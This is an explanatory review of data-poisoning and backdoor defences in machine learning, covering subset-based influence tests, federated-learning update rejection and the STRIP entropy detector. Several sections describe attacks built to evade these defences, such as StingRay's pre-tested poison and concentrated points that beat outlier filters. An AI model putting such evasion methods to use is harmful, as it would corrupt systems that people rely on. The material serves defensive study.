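Testing data in groups requires records of where the data came from. Leaving out one source at a time also fails when several sources do the same damage, because the remaining sources still cause it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) address both problems in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* by training models on many random subsets of the data.

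To demonstrate the problem, they first planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly a model assigned a triggered image to the target class. Removing up to half of the training data at random made no difference. A single image therefore had practically no effect when the model was trained on the full set, and its effect appeared only when the model was trained on about 10% to 50% of the data.

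Since nobody knows in advance which size is right, Lin and colleagues average over several. Let *U*(*S*) be a number that describes a model trained on the subset *S*, such as its accuracy or its confidence in one particular answer. To draw a subset, they choose a probability *p* at random from a list and then include each point with probability *p*. The average marginal effect (AME) of a point *n* is

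AME(*n*) = E[*U*(*S* with *n*) − *U*(*S*)],

where E is the average over random subsets *S* that don't contain *n*. If *p* can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, the AME equals the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. Researchers also use Shapley values to put a value on individual pieces of training data.

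Computing the average directly would take far more trainings than RONI. Lin and colleagues instead use every trained model to learn about every point. When *p* is always 0.5, they write one row for each model, with +1 for each point in its subset and −1 for each point left out, and fit a linear regression that predicts *U* from the row. Each point's coefficient is half its AME. For other values of *p*, they rescale the entries. The regression is a LASSO, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero, so it can work with far fewer models than points as long as few points matter. To limit false alarms, they pair each point with a decoy column that cannot affect any model, and flag the point only if its coefficient clearly exceeds the decoy's.

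If *k* of *N* points have a real effect, the number of models needed grows with *k* log *N*. In the experiments, this number was *c* × *k* × log₂ *N*, with *c* between 8 and 48. The table shows four of the experiments, with model counts calculated from that formula. Precision is the share of flagged units that are poisoned.

| Data and attack | Unit tested | Units | Poisoned units | Models trained | Precision | TPR |
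|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, coloured square as trigger | Image | 50,000 | 50 | about 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, watermark as trigger | Web source | 5,025 | 5 | about 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, text trigger | User | 1,000 | 11 | about 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten characters, flipped labels | User | 3,578 | 10 | about 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |

In the first row, the method found about 44 of the 50 poisoned images and flagged roughly one clean image, at a poisoning rate of only 0.1%. The ImageNet experiment used provenance to group about 1.2 million photographs by web source, so it needed fewer than 800 models. For all but the last row, Lin and colleagues saved further work by fine-tuning a finished model on each subset instead of training from scratch.

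They also combined group and source tests by dividing 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups by time and putting 5 poisoned sources in one group and 10 in another. Searching for the bad groups first and then inside them found 60% of the poisoned sources with about 1,500 models and almost no false alarms. Without the groups, the same number of models found none of the poisoned sources.

The main limitation is that the defender has to know what to test for. In these experiments *U* was the model's confidence in one wrong answer, so the defender already had an input on which the attack had succeeded. The method therefore suits an investigation after an incident much better than a check on new data. With accuracy as *U*, it could check new data, but it would miss backdoors, as RONI does.

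The method also depends on poison being rare. With *c* = 16, it requires about 250 models for each poisoned image in CIFAR-10. If 1,000 images are poisoned (2% of the data set), it requires about 250,000 models, as many as RONI needs for five trials on the whole data set, and the models are much larger than RONI's. In practice the defender also doesn't know *k*, so has to guess how many models to train.

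### Rejecting model updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a model together without sharing their data. The server sends the current model to devices such as phones or hospital computers. Each device trains it further on its own data and sends back the changed parameters. The server combines these local models into a new global model and repeats the process. The server never has the training examples, so it cannot run RONI on them.

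Federated learning also faces a stronger attacker, who controls a device and can send back any parameters without poisoning data. If the server simply averages the local models, one malicious device can change the result arbitrarily. Researchers have therefore proposed more robust ways to combine the models. Krum picks the single local model closest to its neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging, and the median takes the middle value of each.

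Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that these rules stop poisoned data much better than poisoned updates. They used ten days of computation on a graphics card to make 240 poisoned images for a set of 6,000. The images raised the error from 10% to 16% in ordinary training, but by at most two percentage points with the three robust rules. Their own attack, which poisons the updates, estimates in each round the direction in which the global model would move. It then sends local models that push the global model the opposite way but stay close enough to the honest ones to get past the combining rule. With Krum, this attack raised the error in the same experiment from 23% to 85%.

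They then adapted the with-and-without test to model updates. For each local model, the server computes the global model once with it and once without it, then compares the two on its own small validation set. Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) compares their error rates. Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) compares their cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The server then discards the *c* most harmful local models, where *c* is the largest number of malicious devices expected, and combines the rest.

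This takes much less computation than RONI because combining parameters requires no training. With 100 devices, the server computes and evaluates 101 global models per round. In Fang and colleagues' tests, 20 of 100 devices were malicious, the server had 100 validation images, and the devices trained a simple classifier on MNIST. The attacker designed the malicious updates to defeat either Krum or the trimmed mean, and the table gives the resulting error rates.

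| Rule for combining models | Rejection | No attack | Attack designed for Krum | Attack designed for the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | None | 14% | 72% | 13% |
| Krum | ERR | 14% | 62% | 13% |
| Krum | LFR | 14% | 58% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | None | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| Trimmed mean | ERR | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| Trimmed mean | LFR | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Median | None | 13% | 17% | 19% |
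| Median | ERR | 13% | 21% | 25% |
| Median | LFR | 13% | 20% | 13% |

LFR completely cancelled the attack designed for the trimmed mean, under both the trimmed mean and the median. ERR barely helped and sometimes did damage. The size of the validation set probably explains much of the difference between LFR and ERR. With 100 images, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, and one local model among a hundred will often not change it at all, whereas the loss responds to any small shift. LFR adapts an idea from TRIM, a defence for regression models introduced in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). TRIM looks for the subset of training points, and the model fitted to it, that together give the lowest loss. In the same paper's tests, RONI with 50 validation points and five trials raised the prediction error of undefended models by about 18%.

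Neither ERR nor LFR stopped the attack designed for Krum, and removing every model that either rule flagged still left an error of 48%. This is probably the same weakness that provenance grouping has when many sources are bad. Krum chooses one local model, and the attacker's models are all close to each other. If the server removes the chosen one, Krum picks another that is almost identical, so the global model hardly changes and the test detects no harm.

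Rejecting models can also increase the error. With median aggregation, both rules raised the error from the Krum attack, because the server always discards 20 models and some of them were honest. If all 20 were honest, the malicious share would rise from 20% to 25%. Fang and colleagues also warn that the rules slow learning from new kinds of data, since the server can mistake a device with unusual data for an attacker.

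The figures may overstate how well the two rules work, because the attacker designed the updates to defeat Krum or the trimmed mean, not the rejection step. Fang and colleagues also considered only attackers who want the global model to fail in general, not those who plant a backdoor.

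## Poisons that leave measured accuracy unchanged

RONI, the provenance groups and the rejection rules for federated learning all compare models by their accuracy or loss on data that the defender trusts. An attacker who can do damage without moving that number gets past all of them. The comparison reveals poison only if four assumptions hold:

- The damage shows up on the trusted set.
- Each point, or each group that the defender tests, does measurable damage by itself.
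- The trusted set contains no poison.
- The trusted set resembles the inputs that the model will meet later.

The dictionary attack fits these assumptions well, but a more careful attacker has to break only one of them.

### Spam aimed at one future message

Nelson and colleagues call the contractor's attempt to suppress a rival's bid a focused attack. They simulated it on an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. In each run, they picked a random legitimate message as the target and gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each of its words. They then added 300 attack messages to the inbox before training the filter. They give this as 16% of the inbox, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. The attack had the 60% success rate when the attacker guessed 30% of the words. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A well-informed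 attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

A partial guess is enough because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words much more than it lowers the scores of the others. Suppose a rival's product name occurs in 50 of the 2,500 legitimate messages and in no spam, so its raw spam score is 0. Adding 300 attack messages that contain the name raises the score to 0.84. If a word the attacker failed to guess occurs in 50 legitimate and 50 spam messages, its score drops only from 0.50 to 0.47.

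RONI could not tell these messages from ordinary spam because, as Nelson and colleagues explain, a focused message affects one e-mail that has not yet arrived. It also needs only about as many words as that e-mail, while the Usenet attack message contains 90,000. A focused message therefore affects the validation mail about as much as any other spam does, and RONI has to tolerate effects of that size to avoid rejecting ordinary messages.

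A larger trusted set would help little. Suppose one legitimate message in 1,000 is a bid of the kind under attack. A trusted set with 25 legitimate messages, as in the 2008 test, would contain no such bid about 97.5% of the time. Even a set with 1,000 legitimate messages would contain none 37% of the time, and a set with one would show a loss of only 0.1 percentage points. A defender who knows in advance which mail matters most could do better by collecting past bids and checking accuracy on those separately, but this only works for attacks the defender has thought of.

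### Checking the target directly

Target-aware RONI, or tRONI, replaces the trusted set with the target itself. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* introduces it as a tool for use after the model has already made a suspicious mistake. The defender needs the misclassified input and its correct label, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw several small random subsets of the training data, keeping only subsets on which a model learns to classify the target correctly.
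2. Add one suspect training point to each subset and train again.
3. Count how many of the new models get the target wrong.
4. Discard the point if that share exceeds a threshold.
5. Do the same for every other training point, then repeat the whole process with lower thresholds.

With ten subsets, 10,000 training points and three thresholds, this takes about 300,000 trainings, though each uses little data. Messages from a focused attack should fail the test quite easily, because one message containing the target's words would push the target strongly towards spam in a filter trained on so little data. The paper doesn't test that case.

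tRONI cannot replace RONI for checking new data before training, because the defender does not yet have a target to test. In the contractor's case, the customer can run it only after finding the bid in the spam folder, perhaps after the deadline has passed. The customer also has to suspect poisoning. In the tests of Barreno and colleagues, the unpoisoned filter misfiled about 3% of legitimate mail. At that rate, someone who receives 100 legitimate messages a week would see about three such mistakes without any attack.

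### Backdoors and clean accuracy

A trusted set normally contains no examples with the attacker's trigger, because the defender doesn't know what the trigger is. Accuracy on such a set therefore can't show the damage from a backdoor. Gao and colleagues trained backdoored models on several image collections, including GTSRB, which has photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. They compared these models' accuracy on clean inputs with that of a model trained without poison.

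| Images and trigger | Backdoored model, clean accuracy | Benign model, clean accuracy | Difference in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 98.86% | 98.62% | +0.24 | 99.86% |
| MNIST, heart | 98.86% | 98.62% | +0.24 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 87.23% | 88.27% | −1.04 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 87.34% | 88.27% | −0.93 | 100% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 96.22% | 96.38% | −0.16 | 100% |

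The backdoored models scored higher than the benign one on the handwritten digits. This is probably chance, since training twice on the same data can give slightly different models, but a defender who accepts any data that improves accuracy would have accepted the poisoned data. On the traffic signs, the drop in accuracy was too small to notice.

Even the loss of about one point on CIFAR-10 would be hard for a defender to use. Suppose the trusted set has 1,000 images, and on 10% of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the paired difference is then √(0.10/1,000), or 1 percentage point. The loss from the backdoor is about one standard error, so a threshold at that level would reject roughly one harmless batch in six. With 10,000 trusted images, the standard error would fall to 0.3 points and the loss would be easy to detect, but few defenders have that many.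 The loss is also the combined effect of all the poisoned images, and RONI would have to detect each image's share of it.

More complex backdoors lowered clean accuracy more. Gao and colleagues put ten triggers into one CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy was 87.17% when each trigger led to a different class and 86.12% when all ten led to the same class. A backdoor that worked on only seven of the ten classes lowered accuracy to 85.56%, 2.7 points below the benign model. Each figure comes from a single model, so the ranking may not hold up, but a trigger that works on only some classes is plausibly harder to learn.

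RONI could also catch a backdoor of this type because the poisoned images are mislabelled, such as a 3 with a square in the corner and the label 7. A model that sees only one of them in a small base set cannot tell that the square is the reason for the label, and may learn that some 3s are 7s. This lowers accuracy, as ordinary mislabelling does, but the dress-and-coat experiment of Hong and colleagues showed that the effect of one image is tiny. Testing images in batches normally makes harm easier to see, but here it could hide the harm, because with many examples the model learns to associate the label with the square and stops making errors on clean digits.

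### Poison that works only in numbers

The attackers in Gao and colleagues' experiments could change labels. In many systems attackers can't, because engineers or antivirus scanners assign the labels after the data arrives. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* introduces StingRay, a targeted attack that works under this restriction and was designed to pass tests like RONI.

The attacker starts with training examples that are close to the target and already have the label the attacker wants for it, then alters each one slightly so that it shares a few more features with the target. For instance, an attacker with a malicious Android app might take harmless apps and add some of the permissions the malicious app requests. The altered apps are still harmless, so scanners label them harmless, and a detector trained on enough of them starts to treat those permissions as a sign of a harmless app. StingRay's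 designers built such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners. Of the apps built from originals that were rated harmless at the time, 89% were labeled harmless.

The attacker also runs a version of the defender's RONI test in advance. They train small models with and without the new points, discard any point that does too much harm, and finally check that the whole set leaves general performance nearly intact.

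The StingRay attack was tested on four systems: an image classifier for CIFAR-10, the Drebin malware detector, a program that uses tweets and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit, and a program that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The table gives averages for an attacker who knows everything about the system. "Performance kept" is the poisoned model's performance as a share of the unpoisoned model's. Performance means accuracy for the images and, where one class is rare, the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR.

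| System | Poisoned points | Targets changed | Performance kept | Repaired by RONI | Repaired by tRONI | Repaired by micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 16 | 70% | 97% | Not feasible | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| Android malware | 77 | 50% | 99% | 0% | 15% | Rejected all the data |
| Exploit prediction | 7 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Data breaches | 18 | 34% | 98% | Timed out | 20% | 55% |

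The 77 malware points were about 0.1% of the training set. RONI detected none of them, and it flagged no points for the exploit predictor. Even when given the target's correct label, target-aware RONI repaired only 15% of the malware attacks, because no single point was enough to change the target's class. It repaired 40% of the exploit prediction attacks, but the cleaned model kept only 67% of its original performance.

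Micromodels, the small detectors that Cretu and colleagues trained on time slices of the data, worked best on data breaches, where many of the features are time series. They repaired 55% of the attacks and kept 91% of performance. On exploit prediction, they identified the poisoned points but also discarded many genuine examples of exploited flaws. Performance fell to 33% of the original, and none of the targets recovered.

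Two features of the StingRay experiment make RONI look worse than it might otherwise. The defender had no clean data to hold out, so RONI ran without the trusted set that Nelson and colleagues relied on. The comparison of defences also covered only the 97 successful malware attacks on which RONI finished in time. A proper trusted set would probably not have changed the outcome much, though. All 77 points together reduced the malware detector's performance by about 1%, so each point's effect was tiny.

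For the same reason, testing by source or in groups offers little protection. The attacker has checked that even the combined harm is small. To catch the poison, the defender would have to reject a batch for a 1% drop in accuracy, and would then also reject many clean batches.

Limiting what the attacker knows and can change sometimes worked better than testing the data. The malware attack succeeded 50% of the time when the attacker knew every feature the detector used, but only 12% of the time when they knew 60% of the features, and 3% when they knew 20%. Hiding features did not protect the image classifier. Attackers succeeded in 63% of the attacks they launched when they could not see 39% of each image, and in 71% when they could not see 66%, compared with 70% when they saw everything. The exploit predictor resisted attack best, apparently because tweets make up only part of its data and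 the attacker could not edit the vulnerability databases that supply the rest.

### Poison that passes outlier filters

StingRay points do little harm in total outside the target. The attacks of Koh and colleagues do a great deal of harm, but each poisoned point looks normal. They tested them against five filters that discard unusual points without any retraining test:

- L2 measures the distance from a point to the average of its class.
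- The slab filter measures the same distance, but only along the line that joins the two class averages.
- The loss filter discards points that a model trained on all the data fits badly.
- The SVD filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and discards points that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter discards points that are far from their fifth-closest neighbour.

In each test the defender used one of these filters to remove the most unusual 5% of every class. To beat the last three filters, the attacker concentrates the poison in a few places. A point with many copies nearby has close neighbours, and training strongly pushes the model to fit the whole cluster. To beat the first two, the attacker calculates the filter's limits and searches for the most damaging points inside them.

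An attacker can concentrate the poison at a few distinct points and lose almost none of its effect. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two-class linear support vector machines and logistic regression, two distinct points can do whatever a larger set of poisoned points can do, as long as the filter's limits are fixed and convex (any point between two permitted points is also permitted). The attacker needs one point per class and the right number of copies of each. A defender might remove exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

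With 3% poison, the error on IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 29%, even with the filter that worked best. The error rose from about 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish, and it hardly changed for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Koh and colleagues suspect that data with many features and poorly separated classes are easier to attack.

Koh and colleagues also assume an unusually well-informed attacker, who has access to the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or trained less thoroughly, the loss filter reduced the damage significantly, but the attacks remained effective against the other four defenses. All these models were linear, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work on neural networks.

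Limiting the influence of each training point does not necessarily make poison harmless. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, reduces the effect of any one point, but when Koh and colleagues increased it, the error under the L2 filter generally went up. A more heavily regularised model is less able to fit both the poisoned and the clean points, so it fits the clean ones worse.

RONI is not one of the five filters, and Koh and colleagues did not attack it, so these results don't show that it would fail. There is some reason to think it would do better than the filters. Poisoning 3% of the spam collection's 4,137 training messages takes about 124 messages. If each contributed equally to the rise in error from 3% to 24%, each would cause roughly two extra mistakes among the 1,035 test messages, and a small base set would probably make the effect larger. Limiting the harm of each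 message, as StingRay's attacker does, would hinder this attacker, whose whole aim is to lower accuracy, more than one who wants to change a single answer.

### How much trusted data is enough

RONI's advantage over the outlier filters comes from its trusted set. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender who can collect a large amount of trusted data can train on that alone and ignore the suspect data. Otherwise, the defender has to hope that a small trusted set is enough to catch the poison without also rejecting clean points that happen to look unlike the trusted ones. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small set can do this.

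The case for a small trusted set is that measuring a model's accuracy takes much less data than training the model. With 1,000 trusted images, a defender can measure an accuracy of 88% to within about one point, regardless of the model's size. Gao and colleagues needed tens of thousands of training images to reach 88% on CIFAR-10. The small trusted sets of Qi and colleagues are between these two sizes.

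That argument holds for harm that lowers average accuracy. It doesn't cover harm on inputs missing from the trusted set, such as a misfiled bid or an image with a trigger, and including every rare input would require the large trusted set that the defender lacked the resources to build.

A small set is also easier to check by hand, but checking the labels is not enough. Koh and colleagues warn that defences of this kind are especially vulnerable if an attacker gets poison into the trusted data, for instance by using points whose labels look right to a human reviewer. StingRay's altered apps would pass such a review because they really are harmless.

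Poison in the trusted set can even reverse the test's result. In the CIFAR-10 example with the small trigger, if 2% of the trusted images carried the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, the backdoored model would match the labels on all of those images and 87.23% of the rest, for a measured accuracy of 87.5%. The benign model would match the labels on almost none of them and 88.27% of the rest, for a measured accuracy of about 86.5%. The poison would appear to raise accuracy by about one point, so the defender would keep it. This risk is greatest for a defender who, like Nelson and colleagues, takes the trusted set from the training data.

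## Blending an input with others and measuring the entropy: STRIP

Accuracy tests miss a backdoor because their inputs lack the trigger. When the trigger is present, however, the backdoor has to work under varied conditions to be useful to an attacker. Glasses that get an intruder past a face-recognition system are of little use if they work only on one face or in one light. Gao and colleagues use this robustness to detect triggered inputs. They blend the input with other images, which should change the model's answer for a clean input but not for a triggered one.

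The defender needs only a trained model that returns a probability for each class and a small trusted set of clean images. The images don't need labels, because the test never checks whether a prediction is correct. The test also requires no retraining, which accounted for most of RONI's computation.

### The algorithm

When an input *x* arrives, the defender takes these steps:

1. Draw *N* images at random from the trusted set.
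2. Make *N* copies of *x* and blend each copy with one of the drawn images.
3. Run the model on the *N* blends and on *x* itself. The prediction for *x* is the system's ordinary answer.
4. Compute the entropy of each of the *N* predictions and take the average.
5. Flag *x* if the average is at or below a threshold.

Blending means adding two images pixel by pixel, with a weight for each image, so the result looks like a double exposure. The image added to the input needs enough weight to change the model's answer when the input is clean, but not so much that it hides the trigger.

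If H_n is the entropy of the prediction for the *n*th blend, the score of the input is

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / *N*.

The digit example, in which the model classifies an 8 with the square as a 7 whatever is blended in, used only four blends. Gao and colleagues then make 1,000 blends for each of three digits, a 7, a 0 and a 3, with and without the square. The 7 is the most instructive because the model classifies it as a 7 either way, so the label alone doesn't show whether the square is present. The model assigns blends of the clean 7 to a mixture of classes, but it classifies every blend of the 7 with the square as a 7.

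A flag also suggests that the model has a backdoor, since there is no obvious reason for a clean model's predictions to stay the same under blending. But one flag is weak evidence, because at an FPR of 1%, STRIP also flags about one in every 100 clean inputs to a harmless model. The defender would have a much better reason to withdraw the model if flags were far more frequent than that and most of the flagged inputs fell into the same class.

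### What the score measures

The formula takes the entropy of each prediction separately, so the score is low whenever the model is confident about each blend, even if it predicts a different class each time. This differs slightly from Gao and colleagues' description of the score as a measure of how random the predicted classes are.

Suppose a model with three classes gives the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for one blend and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) for another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.16 bits, so STRIP's score is 0.16 bits, even though the two predictions strongly favor different classes. Averaging the two predictions first would give (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), which has an entropy of 1.07 bits.

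The two quantities have a simple relationship, which Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out for several models that each classify the same input:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between the predictions.

The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the predictions are identical. Wimmer and colleagues doubt that these terms measure a model's uncertainty well, but they do not dispute the equation, which also holds when one model classifies *N* blends. STRIP leaves out this disagreement term, which is 1.07 − 0.16 = 0.91 bits in the example.

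The table shows four invented inputs, each with two blends and three classes. The predicted class changes between blends for the clean inputs but not for the triggered ones.

| Input | Predictions for the two blends | STRIP's score (bits) | Entropy of the average prediction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, confident model | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.16 | 1.07 |
| Triggered, confident model | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) twice | 0.16 | 0.16 |
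| Clean, unsure model | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| Triggered, unsure model | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) twice | 1.37 | 1.37 |

STRIP cannot tell a clean input from a triggered one if the model is equally confident about both. It works in practice because the trigger usually keeps the model confident after blending, while a mixture of two ordinary photographs leaves it unsure. The entropies to compare are therefore those in the second and third rows, 0.16 and 1.37 bits.

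The difference matters for models that remain confident about blends of clean images, as the digit model seems to. Its average score on clean digits is only 0.196 bits, about what a model would score if it gave one class 97% and another 3% for every blend. Yet the predicted class of a clean digit varies from blend to blend. Much of the evidence that separates clean digits from triggered ones is probably in this disagreement, which STRIP ignores. STRIP also did worst on the digit model in the original tests.

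The opposite case is a model with low confidence on every input. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran STRIP on models they had trained to do well on under-represented groups of images, such as water birds photographed on land. No entropy threshold caught the triggered images without also catching clean ones. The researchers think the strong regularisation used in this training contributed, since it keeps the model from becoming very confident and so leads to high entropy for every kind of input.

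Regularisation may be only part of the explanation. In some of the same paper's experiments, at a 1% poisoning rate, the trigger worked on only about 20% of images, and no version of the test can detect a trigger that does not control the prediction. The paper's image datasets also have only two classes, so the entropy cannot exceed 1 bit and a blend's prediction can change to only one other class.

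The difference also matters when comparing entropy figures between papers. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), for example, describes STRIP's score as the entropy of the average prediction. A threshold taken from one version of the score and applied to the other could be wrong by most of a bit.

### Setting the threshold from clean data alone

A defender has no triggered inputs to practise on, so the threshold has to come from clean images. Gao and colleagues blend clean held-out images with other clean images and compute a score for each. They assume that these scores follow a bell curve, choose the FPR they are willing to accept, and read the threshold off the curve. The threshold depends on the mean and the standard deviation of the clean scores:

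threshold = mean − *z* × standard deviation,

where *z* is 2.05 for an FPR of 2%, 2.33 for 1% and 2.58 for 0.5%. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the mean was 0.97 bits and the standard deviation 0.30. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27 bits. Gao and colleagues give 0.28, and rounding of the mean and the standard deviation can explain the difference.

The bell curve seems to fit CIFAR-10 well. Among 2,000 clean images, the lowest score was 0.029 bits for the small-trigger model and 0.092 bits for the large-trigger model. These scores lie 3.1 and 3.3 standard deviations below their means, close to the roughly 3.4 expected for the lowest of 2,000 values from a bell curve.

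The fit must be worse for the digits, at least at the low end. Their mean entropy of 0.196 bits is only 2.65 standard deviations above zero, so a normal distribution would give about 0.4% of clean digits a negative entropy, which is impossible. If the defender asks for an FPR below that, the formula gives a negative threshold and the test flags nothing. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem at an FPR of 0.05% and left that setting out.

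The threshold is also specific to one model. At an FPR of 1%, the thresholds in the original tests range from 0.0235 bits on digits to 0.38 bits on CIFAR-10. A defender who replaces or retrains the model has to measure the scores of clean inputs again.

Later implementations set the threshold in other ways. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) ranks the clean scores and, for an FPR of 1%, sets the threshold at the score below which the lowest 1% of clean images fall. This avoids assuming a bell curve but needs more clean images. With 250 of them, the threshold depends on the two or three lowest scores, and the true FPR could easily be half or one and a half times the intended one. The paper applied STRIP to segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and computed an entropy for each pixel. The choice of threshold hardly mattered there because the scores of clean and poisoned images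 overlapped heavily.

In BackdoorBench, a toolkit for comparing attacks and defences, *detection_infer.strip* uses the smallest and largest scores of the blended clean images as thresholds. One unusual clean image can therefore make the lower threshold much smaller. On CIFAR-10 with the small trigger, that threshold would have been 0.029 bits instead of 0.28.

Another open-source version, in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.poison_mitigation*, defaults to 20 blends and a "false acceptance rate" of 1%. Despite the name, this is the share of clean inputs that the test rejects, because clean validation images can't fix the share of poisoned inputs that it accepts. When the test abstains, the software returns an array of zeros in place of probabilities. Developers have to check for this, because code that picks the class with the highest value would usually read the zeros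 as the first class.

All these methods assume that the calibration images are clean. If 2% of them carried the small CIFAR-10 trigger and scored about zero, the mean would fall to 0.95 and the standard deviation would rise to 0.33, so the bell-curve threshold would drop from 0.27 to 0.19 bits. The test would still catch triggered images, because they score so close to zero. If 8% of the calibration images carried the trigger, the threshold would fall below zero and the test would catch nothing. The ranking method fails with fewer triggered images. Once more than 1% of the calibration images carry the trigger, a 1% threshold lies among the triggered images' own scores, and many later triggered inputs would pass.

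### Results on three image collections

The original 2019 experiments used small networks, partly to save computing time. The digit model had 80,758 parameters, the CIFAR-10 model 308,394 and the traffic-sign model 276,587, and no image was larger than 32 by 32 pixels. For each trigger, Gao and colleagues scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images with *N* = 100. They set the threshold from the clean scores, as a defender would, and used the triggered images only to measure how many the test missed.

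The table gives the results at a preset FPR of 1%, the rate that the normal distribution implies. The formula above gives the thresholds.

| Images and trigger | Mean clean score (bits) | Standard deviation | Calculated threshold | Published threshold | Triggered inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.0235 | 0% |
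| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the scores of triggered and clean images were far apart. With the small trigger, the highest score of any triggered image was 0.0000000077 bits, and the lowest score of any clean image was 0.029. With the large trigger, the figures were 0.005 and 0.092. A threshold at the lowest clean score would therefore have classified all of these images correctly. With zero misses among 2,000 images, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

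The digits with the square trigger are the exception, and the paper's summary of its results overlooks them. In the abstract, Gao and colleagues claim an overall false acceptance rate below 1% at a false rejection rate (FPR) of 1%, and in the text they write that the 1% setting always achieves this. With the square, the test missed 1.85% of triggered digits (37 of 2,000) at that setting, 1.1% at an FPR of 2%, and less than 1% only at an FPR of 3%. The claim does hold as an average. In a comparison with other methods, the paper gives STRIP a false acceptance rate of 0.46%, the average of 1.85% and three zeros. The test also missed 1.5% of digits with the heart trigger at an FPR of 0.5%.

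Some misses are harmless because the trigger fails. Gao and colleagues looked at triggered CIFAR-10 images that had passed the test and found that the model no longer put most of them in the target class. This cannot explain the misses on the digits, because the square trigger had an attack success rate of 99.86% and should fail on only about three of 2,000 digits. That leaves at least 34 that probably passed the test and were also put in the target class.

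STRIP also performed slightly worse on a weaker model. A shallower CIFAR-10 network, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, was only about 70% accurate on clean inputs. With the large trigger, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images at an FPR of 1% and 0.9% at 0.5%. It missed none on the eight-layer network, which was about 87% accurate. Gao and colleagues conclude that detection improves as networks get deeper, but two networks are weak evidence for a trend. STRIP failed on the regularised models of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, which were based on ResNet-18 and its roughly 11 million parameters, so a larger, deeper network does not guarantee good detection.

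### Transparent, large and multiple triggers

All the triggers in the table were opaque. An attacker might prefer a faint one that people are less likely to notice, and blending should make a faint trigger even fainter. Gao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by making the small trigger between 50% and 90% transparent. They trained a new backdoored model for each setting and fixed the FPR at 0.5%.

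| Transparency | Attack success rate | Lowest clean score (bits) | Highest triggered score (bits) | Threshold (bits) | Triggered inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.0235 | 0.000004 | 0.1001 | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 0.0314 | almost 0 | 0.1459 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.0323 | 0.0167 | 0.1546 | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.0040 | 0.0172 | 0.1526 | 0% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.0647 | 0.6218 | 0.2247 | 0.10% |

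Even at 90%, when the trigger is almost invisible, the test missed only 0.10% of triggered images. The gap between clean and triggered scores narrows as the trigger fades, though, and at 80% the highest triggered score is above the lowest clean one. The bell-curve threshold still caught every triggered image there, but a threshold at the lowest clean score, as in BackdoorBench, would have missed at least one.

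Another group had much less success with faint triggers. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that STRIP detected 96.32% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, but only 73.95% on GTSRB and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The paper's explanation is that blending also changes the trigger's pixels, so a faint trigger may stop working, and the image then scores like a clean one.

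The explanation is plausible, and the GTSRB figure is far below the 100% of the original tests. But the paper proposes a competing method, so it had a reason to find STRIP's weak points. It also wrongly states in one place that clean images have lower entropy than triggered ones. The outcome probably depends on the blending strength and how faint the trigger is, so a defender should test both on their own model.

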